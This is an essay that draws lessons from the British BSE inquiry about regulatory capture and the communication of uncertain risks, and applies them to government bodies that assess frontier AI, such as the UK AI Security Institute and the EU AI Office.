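# Regulatory capture and the communication of uncertainty about frontier AI risks: lessons of the BSE inquiry

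## What happened with mad cow disease, and who assesses frontier AI now

Bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, is a fatal disease of cattle in which prions, a type of abnormal protein, damage the brain and spinal cord. Infected animals become nervous, tremble and lose strength in their hind legs. Pathologists at a British government laboratory identified the disease in 1986. For most of the next ten years, officials told the public that the risk to people was remote. In March 1996, ministers announced that BSE had probably infected people. A public inquiry under Lord Phillips, a senior judge, then examined the government's files to find out what officials had known and how much they had passed on. It reported in October 2000.

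Governments have since set up bodies to assess the risks of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Like the officials who handled BSE, the people in these bodies have to describe dangers that nobody has yet measured and deal with an industry that their governments want to grow. The BSE case is useful to them mainly because it is so fully documented. There are few other cases in which an outsider can follow a statement about risk from the laboratory to the press release and read the drafts in between.

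### The disease and the dates

Cows on a Sussex farm were dying of an unusual illness by early 1985, but pathologists at the Weybridge laboratory in Surrey did not recognise a new disease until November 1986. The laboratory belonged to the Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food (MAFF), which represented farming interests within government and was also responsible for food safety. By the end of 1987 the laboratory's epidemiologist, John Wilesmith, had traced the outbreak to meat and bone meal, a protein feed that renderers made from the carcasses of cattle, sheep and other animals. Meal containing one infected cow could infect several others, whose carcasses then went into more meal. According to the BSE Inquiry's *Findings and Conclusions* (2000), this recycling turned the disease into an epidemic, and farmers had practised it for decades without anyone objecting.

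In March 1988, about sixteen months after the diagnosis at Weybridge, MAFF told the Chief Medical Officer, Sir Donald Acheson, about BSE. Acheson was the government's senior doctor and worked in the Department of Health, which was responsible for human health. MAFF asked him whether people could go on eating meat from cows that showed signs of the disease. Until then, these cows had gone to the abattoir like any others. Acheson wanted outside experts, so the two departments set up the Southwood Working Party, four scientists under the Oxford zoologist Sir Richard Southwood, which first met that June.

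In July 1988 ministers banned feeding ruminant protein to cattle and sheep. In August, on the Working Party's early advice, they ordered that cattle with symptoms be destroyed. The Working Party reported in February 1989 and judged the risk to people remote.

At this point, infected cattle that did not yet look ill were still going into food, including their brains and spinal cords. In June 1989 the government announced a ban on using the organs most likely to carry the infection. This offal ban took effect in England and Wales that November and covered the brain, spinal cord, spleen, thymus, tonsils and intestines of cattle older than six months.

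The Spongiform Encephalopathy Advisory Committee (SEAC), a standing committee of scientists who advised both departments, started work in April 1990. Within weeks, it learned of a BSE-like disease that pathologists in Bristol had found in a Siamese cat in May. Much of the reassurance about beef rested on the hope that BSE would behave like scrapie, a related disease that had affected British sheep for more than two centuries without any known harm to people or cats. The cat's illness did not prove that people could catch BSE, but it suggested that the new agent could infect a species that scrapie, as far as anyone knew, never had.

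The cattle epidemic peaked in 1992, with over 36,000 cases that year, according to *BSE* (Konold, 2025), an account by a scientist at the government's Animal and Plant Health Agency. Meanwhile, a surveillance unit in Edinburgh was watching for changes in Creutzfeldt–Jakob disease (CJD), a rare and fatal human brain disease in the same family as BSE and scrapie. By early 1996 the unit had found ten patients who were unusually young and whose brain damage looked different from that usually seen in CJD. Doctors came to call the new illness variant CJD (vCJD). On 20 March the Health Secretary, Stephen Dorrell, told the House of Commons that SEAC thought the most likely explanation for these cases was exposure to BSE before the offal ban. Within a week the European Union had banned exports of British beef.

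Konold puts the number of BSE cases in United Kingdom cattle at more than 180,000. That figure excludes infected animals slaughtered before anyone noticed symptoms, and the millions of mostly healthy cattle that the government destroyed as a precaution after 1996. The BSE Inquiry counted over 80 people, most of them young, who had died or were thought to be dying when its members signed their report in 2000. The surveillance unit's count of human cases in the United Kingdom later reached 178 and has barely changed in the past decade. The Wikipedia article *Variant Creutzfeldt–Jakob disease* gives the same figure as of 2020, with 50 more cases in the rest of the world.

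The disease has nearly disappeared from British cattle. Government vets tested 92,324 cattle in Great Britain in 2025 and confirmed two cases, both of a rare "atypical" form that has no link to contaminated feed, according to the *Annual report to Parliament on the monitoring programme for transmissible spongiform encephalopathies*. In 2024 they tested 98,862 and found one atypical case and one classical case. In June 2025 the World Organisation for Animal Health recognised the whole of the United Kingdom as a negligible risk for classical BSE, its best grade, almost four decades after the first diagnosis.

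### Why the human risk stayed unknown

BSE belongs to a family of diseases that develop slowly. A cow with BSE typically fell ill about five years after eating infected feed. In people the delay can be much longer. Doctors studying kuru, a related disease that spread through funeral cannibalism in Papua New Guinea, recorded incubation periods of several decades. So when people asked in 1990 whether anybody had caught BSE from beef, doctors could not answer by looking for cases in hospitals.

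The absence of human cases in the early years was little evidence that beef was safe. Suppose that beef became dangerous in 1985 and that the disease takes at least eight years to show itself in a person (both numbers are only for illustration). A doctor who looked for human cases in 1990 would then find none, whether beef was deadly or harmless. Under Bayes' rule, one updates a belief by multiplying its prior odds by the probability of the observation if the belief is true, divided by the probability of the observation if the belief is false. Here both probabilities are 1, so the odds do not change. Someone who began with a one in twenty chance that BSE infects people should still have put it at one in twenty in 1990, after years without a single case.

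The absence of cases was a little more informative than that. Nobody knew the shortest possible incubation period, and if it had been two or three years, some cases should have appeared early. But the absence was still much weaker evidence than it sounded. Other kinds of evidence could change estimates of the risk sooner, which is why the cat mattered. Laboratory work could also help, though experimenters had to wait months or years for their animals to fall ill.

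The size of the danger remained unclear even after 1996, when the link between BSE and vCJD was no longer much in doubt. In 2000 the epidemiologist Azra Ghani and colleagues published projections in *Nature* of the eventual number of vCJD deaths in Great Britain. The figures that fitted the data ranged from under a hundred to about 136,000. Almost all of that range came from not knowing the incubation period. A few dozen early deaths could be most of a small epidemic or the start of a very large one. So far, the number of deaths has been very near the bottom of the range, but it could still rise, because the longest incubations may not have run out and researchers believe that a person's genes affect susceptibility.

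In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight used "risk" for cases where one can estimate a probability, from past frequencies or from the known structure of the thing, and "uncertainty" for cases where one cannot. House insurers deal in risk because they have records of many houses and fires. BSE involved both. By the early 1990s, vets had seen tens of thousands of cattle cases and could forecast the following year's number with some confidence. For people, they had no cases and did not know the dose or the strength of the species barrier.

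Part of Knight's distinction is useful for communicating risk, whatever one thinks about the philosophy of probability. A probability drawn from 10,000 cases deserves different treatment from one drawn from an analogy with sheep, because a single new fact can overturn the second. A listener who hears only the word "remote" cannot tell which kind is meant. Many statisticians reject Knight's distinction because they regard a probability as a degree of belief, which anyone can always give, and think a person who refuses to give one is only hiding a guess. They are partly right, because ministers had to decide what to do about cattle brains in 1989, and any decision implied some view of the odds.

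### How the Inquiry worked

The government announced the Inquiry on 22 December 1997 and set it up three weeks later. Phillips sat with June Bridgeman, a former senior civil servant, and Malcolm Ferguson-Smith, a professor of genetics. Their terms of reference, which the BSE Inquiry (2000) put on its website along with the evidence, were to set out the history of the two diseases and of the official response, and to judge whether that response had been adequate, "taking into account the state of knowledge at the time". That last condition gives some protection against hindsight, since an official who was wrong in 1989 for good reasons should be judged favourably. The Inquiry did credit most of those responsible.

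The Inquiry had no statutory powers, and witnesses came voluntarily, according to The National Archives' *Records of the Inquiry into BSE*. Hearings began in March 1998. The first phase had seven stages, each with witnesses from a different field. The Inquiry's members collected facts from scientists, farmers, companies, local authorities, civil servants, former ministers and the families of people who had died. In the second phase, they went back over disputed points and heard from people they might criticise. Altogether, they held 138 days of oral hearings and gathered more than 1,000 statements from more than 630 people.

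They also had the departments' own papers, which are probably better evidence about communication than the testimony. Civil servants writing memos in 1989 lacked the hindsight of witnesses in 1998, and mostly did not expect strangers to read what they wrote. A reader can compare a memo with the public statement of the same week and see which doubts were left out.

The Inquiry covered events only up to 20 March 1996, the day of Dorrell's announcement. Its members therefore did not judge the export crisis, the mass slaughter of cattle, or later reforms such as the Food Standards Agency, which opened in April 2000 and took over food safety from MAFF. The Inquiry's findings are strong evidence about what went wrong, but showing that a particular reform fixed it requires other evidence.

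### Capture and sponsorship

A common explanation of the BSE affair is that MAFF had been captured by farmers. Regulatory capture occurs when an industry's influence leads its regulator to consistently serve the industry instead of the public. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss define it similarly in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), but also require that the industry intended this result.

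This definition is narrower than everyday usage. It excludes a single decision that is generous to industry. It also excludes a long run of bad decisions that officials reached on their own, perhaps because they feared a public panic or misread the science, even if the industry benefited greatly. Telling such mistakes from capture requires knowing how officials reached their decisions, which an agency's output alone rarely reveals.

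A sponsor department represents an industry's interests inside government. In Britain this is an ordinary and open role, which includes telling ministers what a new rule would cost steelmakers or dairy farmers before they decide on it. MAFF did this for farming and food, and the same ministry had to decide what to tell the public about beef. Having both duties makes capture easier, but it does not show that capture took place, and the BSE Inquiry cleared MAFF of any policy of favouring producers at consumers' expense.

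### Who assesses frontier AI

"Frontier" is a relative term, and today's frontier model may be unremarkable in a year. A handful of companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, now build the leading models. "General-purpose" means that the same model can write software, answer medical questions or run a long task on a computer, though it was not designed for any one of these. This makes the possible harms hard to list in advance. Governments worry most about models that could help someone break into computer networks or make a biological weapon, and about models that act against their operators' instructions.

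Some of these harms have already been recorded, so an assessor can begin to estimate how often they occur, but nobody has a frequency for the catastrophic ones. As with BSE in 1990, the same hazard is partly a risk and partly an uncertainty, and a phrase such as "low risk" could refer to either.

The public bodies that deal with frontier AI have very different powers, though news reports tend not to distinguish between them. A regulator, such as the European Commission's AI Office, can give orders and punish those who disobey. The AI Office enforces the European Union's AI Act against companies that supply general-purpose models, and since August 2026 it has had the power to demand documents from them, evaluate their models and fine them.

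An AI institute is a government body that tests frontier models and advises on them, usually without the power to compel companies to cooperate. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its staff run their own experiments, often on unreleased models, but they rely on the companies to provide those models voluntarily. The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Department of Commerce.

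An advisory panel consists of outside experts who weigh evidence, mostly produced by others, and give an opinion. The AI Act provides for a scientific panel of independent experts, whose members can send the AI Office a formal alert if they suspect that a model poses a concrete risk across the Union. Only the AI Office can decide whether to act on the alert.

The bodies of the BSE years fit this scheme only roughly. SEAC and the temporary Southwood Working Party were advisory panels, while MAFF was both a regulator and a sponsor department. The closest counterpart to an AI institute was probably the Weybridge laboratory, a part of MAFF where government scientists examined the hazard directly. UK AISI differs from SEAC in that its staff do experiments, whereas SEAC's members mostly read about them.

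BSE and frontier AI can be compared because the work of assessing them has the same stages. Specialists with incomplete evidence about a new hazard write an assessment for officials, the officials turn it into advice, ministers or agencies publish some version of that advice, and somebody has to change it when the facts change. With BSE, doubts got lost at several of these points. It is reasonable to ask whether they could get lost at the same points in an AI body, and what arrangements would prevent it.

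The likeness does not show that any AI body is captured. That would take evidence about the body itself, and there is far less of it than there was for BSE. No judge has gone through the internal files of UK AISI or CAISI, so outsiders must rely mainly on what these bodies and the companies choose to publish. The hazards also differ. BSE was one disease with one main route of spread, and the chief difficulty was that it developed slowly. AI companies replace their models every few months, so an assessment can be out of date before it is finished. MAFF could ban cattle brains from food, but UK AISI cannot keep a model off the market, and a company that disliked its findings could decline to hand over its next model.

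## Telling capture by an industry from fear of public panic

Many of MAFF's critics thought it made reassuring statements because it worked for farmers. The Inquiry considered this charge in the first volume of its report. Its members found the claim that MAFF had favoured producers in its policy, meaning the bans, the slaughter orders and their timing, "without foundation". They saw more force in the charge when it was applied to MAFF's public statements, since a ministry with a duty to promote beef had an obvious reason to make beef sound safe.

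The main explanation given for how officials communicated about BSE is fear of public panic rather than capture by industry. Officials thought the risk was remote and feared that discussing it openly would start an irrational scare. The Inquiry described the result as an approach to public information "whose object was sedation".

Anyone judging an AI body needs to distinguish capture by industry from fear of public panic, because they call for different remedies. Moving a testing body out of a department that promotes AI might reduce capture, but it would do little about officials who think the public cannot be trusted to hear about uncertainty.

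### Health officials and the diet survey

The best evidence against capture is how the Department of Health behaved. It had a conflict of interest over drugs, because it sponsored the drug industry, but none over food. If MAFF had reassured people out of loyalty to producers, health officials should have been franker, but the Inquiry found them just as eager to reassure. In May 1990, soon after the news of the infected cat, Acheson announced that everyone could safely eat British beef.

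This comparison is weakened because health officials got most of their facts about cattle from MAFF, and the two departments relied on the same outside scientists. If farming interests had influenced what MAFF passed on, health officials could have repeated it in good faith. But Acheson had his own medical staff and a reputation to lose, and he had shown in 1988 that he would not simply approve what MAFF wanted, so it seems unlikely that he was only passing on a farming message.

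The Inquiry's members also asked more than 270 witnesses whether they had changed their diet because of BSE. If an official had called beef safe in public but quietly stopped buying it, that would show the official did not believe the public statement. The witnesses' answers were consistent with the Inquiry's conclusion that officials had believed their own reassurances.

This is modest evidence. The witnesses answered years later, when admitting they had given up beef would have been embarrassing. Their diets also show only what they thought of the food they ate themselves. Someone could have kept eating good steak while doubting the safety of cheap pies and burgers, which were more likely to contain scraps of nervous tissue. Still, if officials had secretly thought beef was dangerous, some sign of it should have turned up in their answers or their memos.

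### The case that policy favoured producers

Van Zwanenberg and Millstone, two researchers at the University of Sussex, read much of the same evidence as the Inquiry but disagreed with it about policy. They argue in *‘Mad cow disease’ 1980s–2000*, a chapter for the European Environment Agency, that the government covertly put agricultural sales ahead of public health. They find it hard to see how the Inquiry's own evidence supports its verdict on MAFF. Their argument rests largely on particular decisions, so readers can check it against the reasons recorded for them.

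In February 1988 senior MAFF officials advised the Agriculture Minister, John MacGregor, to have cattle with symptoms of BSE slaughtered instead of sold for food, and to compensate their owners. MacGregor refused, and his private secretary recorded his reasons. He could not see what savings would pay for the scheme. Sugar beet growers had been using the same argument to ask for compensation, and he had publicly rejected it. He also thought that slaughter would make the export position "much worse, not better". Van Zwanenberg and Millstone estimate that compensation for cases recorded up to mid-1988 would have cost about £1.5 million.

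Only the third reason is what one would expect from a captured minister. A slaughter scheme would have paid cattle farmers for sick animals, and MacGregor was protecting public money from them, as he had from the beet growers. Van Zwanenberg and Millstone partly allow for this when they say the government was trying to limit public spending as well as harm to the food industry. But a department that puts its budget before public health has failed in a different way from one captured by an industry.

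Their second example is the offal ban of 1989. According to van Zwanenberg and Millstone, MAFF chose the banned tissues because they were easy for abattoirs to remove and had the lowest commercial value. Judging by related diseases, liver probably carried some infection too, but it was worth money and stayed on sale. The ban also exempted calves under six months because of cost, since abattoirs did not normally split calf carcasses and would have had to pay more to remove the spinal cords. Exempting calves made sense only if cows could not pass BSE to their calves, but vets already knew that ewes passed scrapie to their lambs.

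The cheap tissues included the brain and spinal cord, which any scientist reasoning from scrapie would have banned first. A ban designed only for safety would therefore have looked much like one designed only to limit cost. The two would have differed over liver and calves, where cost seems to have influenced the decision.

The decision about pig and poultry feed is harder to defend. Before ministers banned feeding ruminant protein to cattle and sheep in 1988, officials had considered and rejected a ban covering all farm animals. A full ban would have taken away the renderers' main market, because pigs and poultry ate most of the meal they produced. The Chief Veterinary Officer, Keith Meldrum, admitted privately that nobody knew whether pigs could become infected. For about six years, feed meant for pigs and poultry contaminated cattle feed, which greatly prolonged the epidemic.

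The Inquiry responded to this sort of evidence by calling the measures proportionate precautions. Nobody had shown in 1988 or 1989 that BSE could infect people, and a precaution against an unproved danger needs a limit. The critics accept this to some extent. They estimate that eliminating the disease would have meant slaughtering almost the whole national herd, at a cost of £12–15 billion, and they do not argue that the government should have paid it. In the Inquiry's view, officials who asked what a further measure would cost abattoirs were doing their job properly. The Inquiry did criticise the timing, design and enforcement of several measures. Van Zwanenberg and Millstone reply that it concentrated on procedure and was reluctant to discuss how proportionate the policy had been.

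Both sides accept that officials considered costs to the trade when making these decisions. They disagree about whether officials gave those costs too much weight, and listing the decisions cannot settle that.

The recorded motives are also hard to separate. In February 1990 environmental health officers warned MAFF that abattoir workers were contaminating head meat when they split skulls to take out the brains. The officers suggested removing the meat first, which would have been cheap. A senior official advised against any new rule on the grounds that it "would fuel debate on BSE generally" and lead to demands for action on spinal cords, with "grave consequences for the industry and for the export trade". His worries about the public and the industry overlapped because a scare about beef would also have ruined beef farmers.

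Beck, Kewell and Asenova (2007), in *BSE Crisis and Food Safety Regulation*, object that the Inquiry did not address the undue influence of interest groups. That goes too far, because the Inquiry did consider the charge that MAFF favoured producers, and rejected it. But whether MAFF favoured producers is a narrower question than how farming organisations tried to influence it. Beck and colleagues compare Britain with Germany, where officials also told the public that BSE posed no significant risk. Germany found its first infected German-born cow in November 2000, and two ministers resigned within weeks. Germans then began to question what they called an "iron triangle" of rural politicians, farming interests and government agencies. The similarity between the two countries is suggestive, but it does little to identify the cause, since officials who feared a scare would also have reassured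 the public.

### How an industry captures a regulator, and how to prove it

The economist George Stigler's classic account of capture, published in 1971, starts from material interest. Suppose that a weak rule saves each of a hundred companies £500,000 a year and costs each of fifty million consumers £1 (the figures are invented). The total gain and the total loss are equal, but each company will pay for lawyers and lobbyists to keep the rule weak, while hardly any consumer will write a letter over £1. Officials therefore hear mostly from one side, year after year, without anyone having to bribe them. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) applies this reasoning to AI and argues that the danger grows where technology changes quickly, companies know more than regulators, and a few companies hold most of the resources.

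A regulator can also depend on an industry for information. Lodge and Hood (2024), in *The Risk of Risk Regulation*, treat this as the basic dilemma in regulating dangerous industries. Regulators who keep close to companies learn how the plant or process works but may come to see problems as the companies do, while those who keep their distance are more independent but know less. Lodge and Hood review thirty years of proposed remedies, including citizens' panels and strict legal liability, and do not expect anyone to resolve the dilemma in the next thirty.

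Capture through a shared outlook is the hardest kind to detect. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), call it cultural capture and trace it to common identity, personal networks and status. Officials who trained with people in the industry, or who admire them, may adopt their assumptions without any pressure. *Regulation and NLP (RegNLP)* (2023) adds a route specific to recent technology policy, in which scientists with large social media followings sway policymakers partly because they are popular. Millstone and van Zwanenberg's history of MAFF (2005) describes how it became an institution oriented towards producers. If they are right, its officials might have favoured farmers without being lobbied by them. The diet survey could not have detected this, because an official who had absorbed the industry's view of beef would have eaten it without worry.

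With so many possible routes, it is easy to find signs of capture in almost any agency. Carpenter and Moss therefore proposed a demanding standard of proof in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*. An investigator first has to say what the public interest required, clearly enough for others to challenge the account, and then show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's. The investigator also has to show that the industry set out to cause this shift and that its actions explain a good part of it. Carpenter and Moss distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation at all, from weak capture, where regulation still helps but less than it should.

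The evidence supports about half of the case that industry captured MAFF. It is reasonable to say that the public interest required keeping infected protein out of all animal feed once the danger of contamination was clear, and that the decision on pigs and poultry served the renderers instead. It is harder to show that the industry acted to get that decision. In the quoted memos, officials work out for themselves what a rule would cost, and they record no demand from renderers or farmers.

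Before the offal ban, the pet food and meat products industries told MAFF that they would voluntarily remove cattle offal from their products, and ministers acted partly because they did not want to be upstaged. Companies that had captured a regulator to keep costs down would not behave this way, though these were not the same companies as the renderers.

"Not proved" seems a better verdict on policy than the Inquiry's "without foundation", because the decision on feed gives the charge some foundation. The Inquiry also had no power to demand papers from companies, so it was better placed to find out what officials thought than what the industry had asked them to do.

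### The Fukushima commission

A Japanese inquiry into a nuclear accident reached the opposite conclusion. In March 2011 a tsunami cut the power at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, and three reactors melted down. Japan's parliament appointed an independent commission under Kiyoshi Kurokawa, a professor of medicine, and gave it legal powers to investigate. The commission reported in July 2012 that the accident was man-made and that the relationship between the nuclear regulators and the plant's operator, TEPCO, was a typical case of regulatory capture.

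Some of the background resembled that of BSE. The nuclear safety agency was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power. Regulators had publicly committed themselves to the idea that the plants were safe, which made them reluctant to write new rules. The regulators and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami high enough to flood the site could cut off all its electricity, but the agency never ordered the company to prepare for one.

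The commission also had evidence of a kind that the BSE files seem to lack. It found that regulators asked the operators about their intentions whenever a new regulation was due. In one case Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission, a separate advisory body, told operators that they need not plan for a prolonged loss of all power at a plant, then asked them to write the justification. The regulator thus used the industry's own reasoning about the hazard that later destroyed the reactors. Carpenter and Moss would still want proof of what the industry intended, but the commission had a documented link between the companies and the rule.

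Both countries had a ministry with conflicting duties and officials who were afraid to disturb public confidence. The commission based its finding of capture on more than these two facts, and a finding of capture against an AI body would also need more.

### A short test

Officials would issue a reassuring press release whether they were captured by an industry, sincerely mistaken or afraid of public panic, so the release doesn't help distinguish these explanations. The table lists observations that are more useful for this.

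| What to look at | If an industry has captured the body | If officials are sincerely mistaken | If officials fear a panic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private and public views of the risk | They may differ, or match if officials share the industry's outlook | They match | Officials are more doubtful in private |
| Reasons given in memos and drafts | Costs to companies, sometimes in the companies' own words | Readings of the science | Likely reactions of the press and public |
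| A safety measure that is cheap for the industry but would alarm people | Officials adopt it | They adopt it if they think the science supports it | They resist it |
| A measure that is costly for the industry but would attract little notice | They resist it | They adopt it if they think the science supports it | They adopt it |
| Officials elsewhere with no tie to the industry | They are franker | They make the same mistake if they have the same evidence | They reassure just as much |

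The two rows about safety measures are probably the most useful, because they depend on what officials did, not how they explained it. BSE provides an example of each. Making the disease notifiable, so that farmers had to report it, would have cost the trade little directly. MAFF at first rejected the idea partly for fear of panic; as one official put it, this "might imply to the general public we know something they don't". MAFF also rejected a ban on the meal in pig and poultry feed. That looks more like service to an industry, because a ban would have cost the renderers a great deal and would probably have frightened few shoppers, who were not worried about pork.

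The test fails when a scare would itself cost the industry money. When MAFF's Chief Veterinary Officer first told the minister about BSE, he warned that publicity might lead to "hysterical demands for immediate, draconian Government measures" and to other countries refusing British cattle. An official who wanted to protect exports could have written this, and so could one who wanted to keep the public calm. In such cases, the only evidence of much help is how officials treated measures that nobody outside the trade would notice.

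The table omits a fourth possibility, that the government was pursuing a goal of its own. MacGregor, for example, wanted to save money. A government may also go easy on an industry because it wants economic growth or an advantage over a rival country, without the industry having to ask. This can serve the public just as badly as capture does, but an investigator who calls it capture will look for those responsible among lobbyists, when the decision came from ministers.

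### What research on AI policy has found

In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with experts on AI policy, asking what capture would look like in American policy and how companies were trying to bring it about. Most of the experts were in the United States, and none worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. Most did not think that American policy on general-purpose AI was captured at the time, though many worried about the high level of industry influence. They mainly worried that companies would obtain weak rules or none, whereas Stigler's followers have usually worried about strict rules that keep out competitors.

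In 15 of the 17 interviews, experts said that companies exert influence through agenda-setting, which means helping to decide which problems policymakers discuss. Direct advocacy came up in 13 interviews, influence over academic research in 10 and the management of information in 9. These figures do not measure how well each channel works. The researchers also had trouble with the first step in Carpenter and Moss's standard. When asked what AI regulation should achieve in the public interest, the interviewees gave 14 goals. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, but no other goal came up in more than 7. Without some agreement about what the public interest requires, it is hard to show that a policy has departed from it.

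The interviews record opinion from an early stage, when there was little American AI regulation to capture. Wei and colleagues warned that accusations of capture could be premature while the rules were still under debate. They also doubted that some accusations were sincere, since companies accuse one another of seeking capture when it suits them.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is more sceptical and argues against a central government regulator for AI, partly because companies might capture it, which can happen without corruption. It also raises a danger that most of this literature overlooks. AI threatens the income of doctors, lawyers, teachers and media companies, and these groups might influence an AI regulator to serve their own interests. Even a regulator that was hard on AI companies could therefore be captured by one of these groups.

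*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) uses much stronger language, calling on policymakers and the public to treat capture by AI companies and governments as an emergency. The paper lists 27 mechanisms of capture, from lobbying to retaliation against whistleblowers, and identifies 249 instances of them in 100 news articles, 75 from Reuters. The most common types were attempts to shape public debate and to get round existing laws, and the usual justification was that regulation stifles innovation.

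The study gives a useful picture of what companies do, but it does not show how often they succeed, and Birhane and colleagues state that they did not try to measure the extent of capture. Newspapers report on conflict and scandal, so a count taken from news articles is likely to contain plenty of both. Some of the examples they take from earlier reporting could be the start of a proper case for capture. They describe how successive drafts of the European code of practice for general-purpose AI, written with industry participation, became weaker until protections for human rights were optional. These drafts can be compared, but establishing capture would also require evidence that the companies' interventions caused the changes and that the earlier text served the public better.

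American agencies usually have to invite public comments before they make a rule, and one theory of capture holds that companies use this stage to overwhelm officials with technical material that nobody else can match. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) tested part of this theory on 2,664 comments about 40 proposed rules and requests for information related to AI. They used language models to extract the sources each comment cited, and checked samples by hand.

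Companies cited less than most other commenters. A typical business comment cited about four sources, compared with nearly ten for a university comment of the same length. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses. Companies did not cite their own work unusually often, but when they did, 64 per cent of the research they cited had not yet been peer reviewed, against 38.5 per cent for universities. Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means of information capture.

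"Alone" matters here, as they acknowledge, because companies can also reach officials in other ways, including lobbying and testimony to Congress. A company that can meet officials privately has less need to cite sources. Trade associations, which often speak for the same companies, cited laws and government documents much more than individual businesses did, so the industry as a whole cited more sources than the figures for companies suggest. The study also measured what went into the process, not how it affected the final rules, so its results count against only one mechanism in one channel.

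This work shows that AI companies work hard to influence policy and have many ways of doing so. It does not show that they have captured AI policy in general, and the evidence that they have captured UK AISI or CAISI is much weaker still. These researchers mostly studied laws, lobbying and public debate. None of them compared an AI institute's private assessment of a model with the version it published, the kind of comparison that did most to explain the BSE case.

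They also said little about the rival explanations. Cataloguing industry influence does not show how often officials softened a warning because they feared the headlines. Birhane and colleagues did find that "national interest" was one of the three most common justifications for treating AI companies leniently. But a minister who makes that argument may have got it from a company or may have believed it already, and counting news articles does not show which.

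## Working out which way industry pressure bends the message

Industry pressure can lead a body to reassure people, as the BSE case suggests. It can also lead the body to exaggerate its doubts, so that ministers wait for more research, or to warn about some companies' products while keeping quiet about others. An investigator who looks only for reassurance will miss the other two effects.

Hiding uncertainty about a product's risks helps an industry when customers would stop buying if they knew about that uncertainty. British officials called the risk from beef remote without explaining how little evidence they had, which helped beef sales whatever their motives were. This works only until scientists publish signs of harm. After that, a company has more to gain by making the evidence look uncertain.

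### How cigarette companies used doubt

In 1950 the British epidemiologists Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill compared 649 men with lung cancer to 649 male patients without it. Two of the cancer patients were non-smokers, against 27 of the others. As more such studies appeared, the heads of the big American cigarette companies met in New York in December 1953 to agree on a response. The following month they ran an advertisement in more than 400 newspapers, in which they told readers that authorities disagreed about the cause of lung cancer and promised money for research. Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway tell the story in *Merchants of Doubt* (2010).

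Tobacco companies could avoid restrictions by making the government less sure that cigarettes killed, without convincing anyone that they were safe. Suppose a government will restrict a product once it is 80 per cent sure that the product kills, and the evidence justifies 90 per cent (the figures are invented). The industry then only has to lower the government's confidence to 75 per cent. Funding research on air pollution or heredity helped, because each study gave officials another possible cause to consider. Many of the industry's objections were true individually. For example, a statistical link does not by itself prove a cause. But scientists also found that heavier smokers ran a higher risk and that the risk fell among people who gave up, which this objection did not explain.

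Manufactured doubt is uncertainty that someone exaggerates in order to delay regulation. It is hard to tell from honest caution without private documents, but many such documents exist for the tobacco industry. In early 1953 Claude Teague, a chemist at the cigarette company R.J. Reynolds, reviewed the research and told his employer that clinical studies tended to confirm the link between heavy smoking and lung cancer. In 1969 an executive at Brown & Williamson, another cigarette company, wrote that "doubt is our product". In 2006 federal judge Gladys Kessler ruled that the cigarette companies had defrauded the public for decades.

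Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell similarly argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that calls to wait for better evidence about AI can delay the rules that would make companies produce it. They seem right about the effect, but it does not establish bad faith. A lobbyist who points out that nobody has measured the odds of an AI catastrophe is telling the truth. To call this manufactured doubt, we would need something like Teague's memo, showing that the AI company privately thought the danger better established than it admitted.

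### Why AI developers warn about AI

The tobacco comparison is flawed because the leading AI developers repeatedly tell the public how dangerous AI could be. In May 2023 the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The scientists who advised on BSE faced no such warnings from farmers about beef. An AI institute that wanted to please the companies could therefore overstate a risk as well as understate it.

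People disagree about why the companies do this. The executives say they mean it, and academics who don't sell AI models, such as Yoshua Bengio, signed the same statement.

Others think that AI companies raise the alarm to win rules that small competitors cannot afford. If complying with a rule costs £5 million a year, a company with billions in revenue will hardly notice, while a start-up with £10 million may have to close. The investor Marc Andreessen made a similar argument in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023). He borrowed the economist Bruce Yandle's example of bootleggers, who gained from the laws against alcohol that Baptists wanted on moral grounds. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering".

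A company can also sound a general alarm about AI while reassuring people about its own model. If it calls AI dangerous and presents itself as the careful developer, it gives customers a reason to buy from it and governments a reason to let it carry on. Karen Hao criticises this kind of reasoning at OpenAI in *Empire of AI* (2025). Anthropic has openly argued a version of it, saying that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have safety-focused companies at the frontier. A company could sincerely believe this argument and still profit from making it.

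What companies lobby for is a better guide than what they say, since rules cost them money. In September 2025 Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a Californian law that makes frontier developers publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The law's heaviest duties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, so it would be a poor way to burden start-ups, though Sacks complained that state laws of this kind damage them anyway. Anthropic already published such a framework, so supporting the law demanded little of it. But that June its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also argued publicly against a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, which would have freed Anthropic and other developers from such rules.

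OpenAI moved in the other direction. In 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested to senators that a new agency should license the most capable models. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House for relief from state AI laws, and in May Altman told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". A company that wanted costly licences to keep out rivals would not have dropped the idea just as its lead came under threat. The change also makes it harder to read Altman's original proposal as sincere, though he could believe in the danger and still think that licensing would do more harm by slowing America down against China.

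The companies also fund political campaigns that oppose each other. In August 2025 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen's investment firm backed a political fund of more than $100 million to fight strict AI laws. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side. So officials may face industry pressure from both directions.

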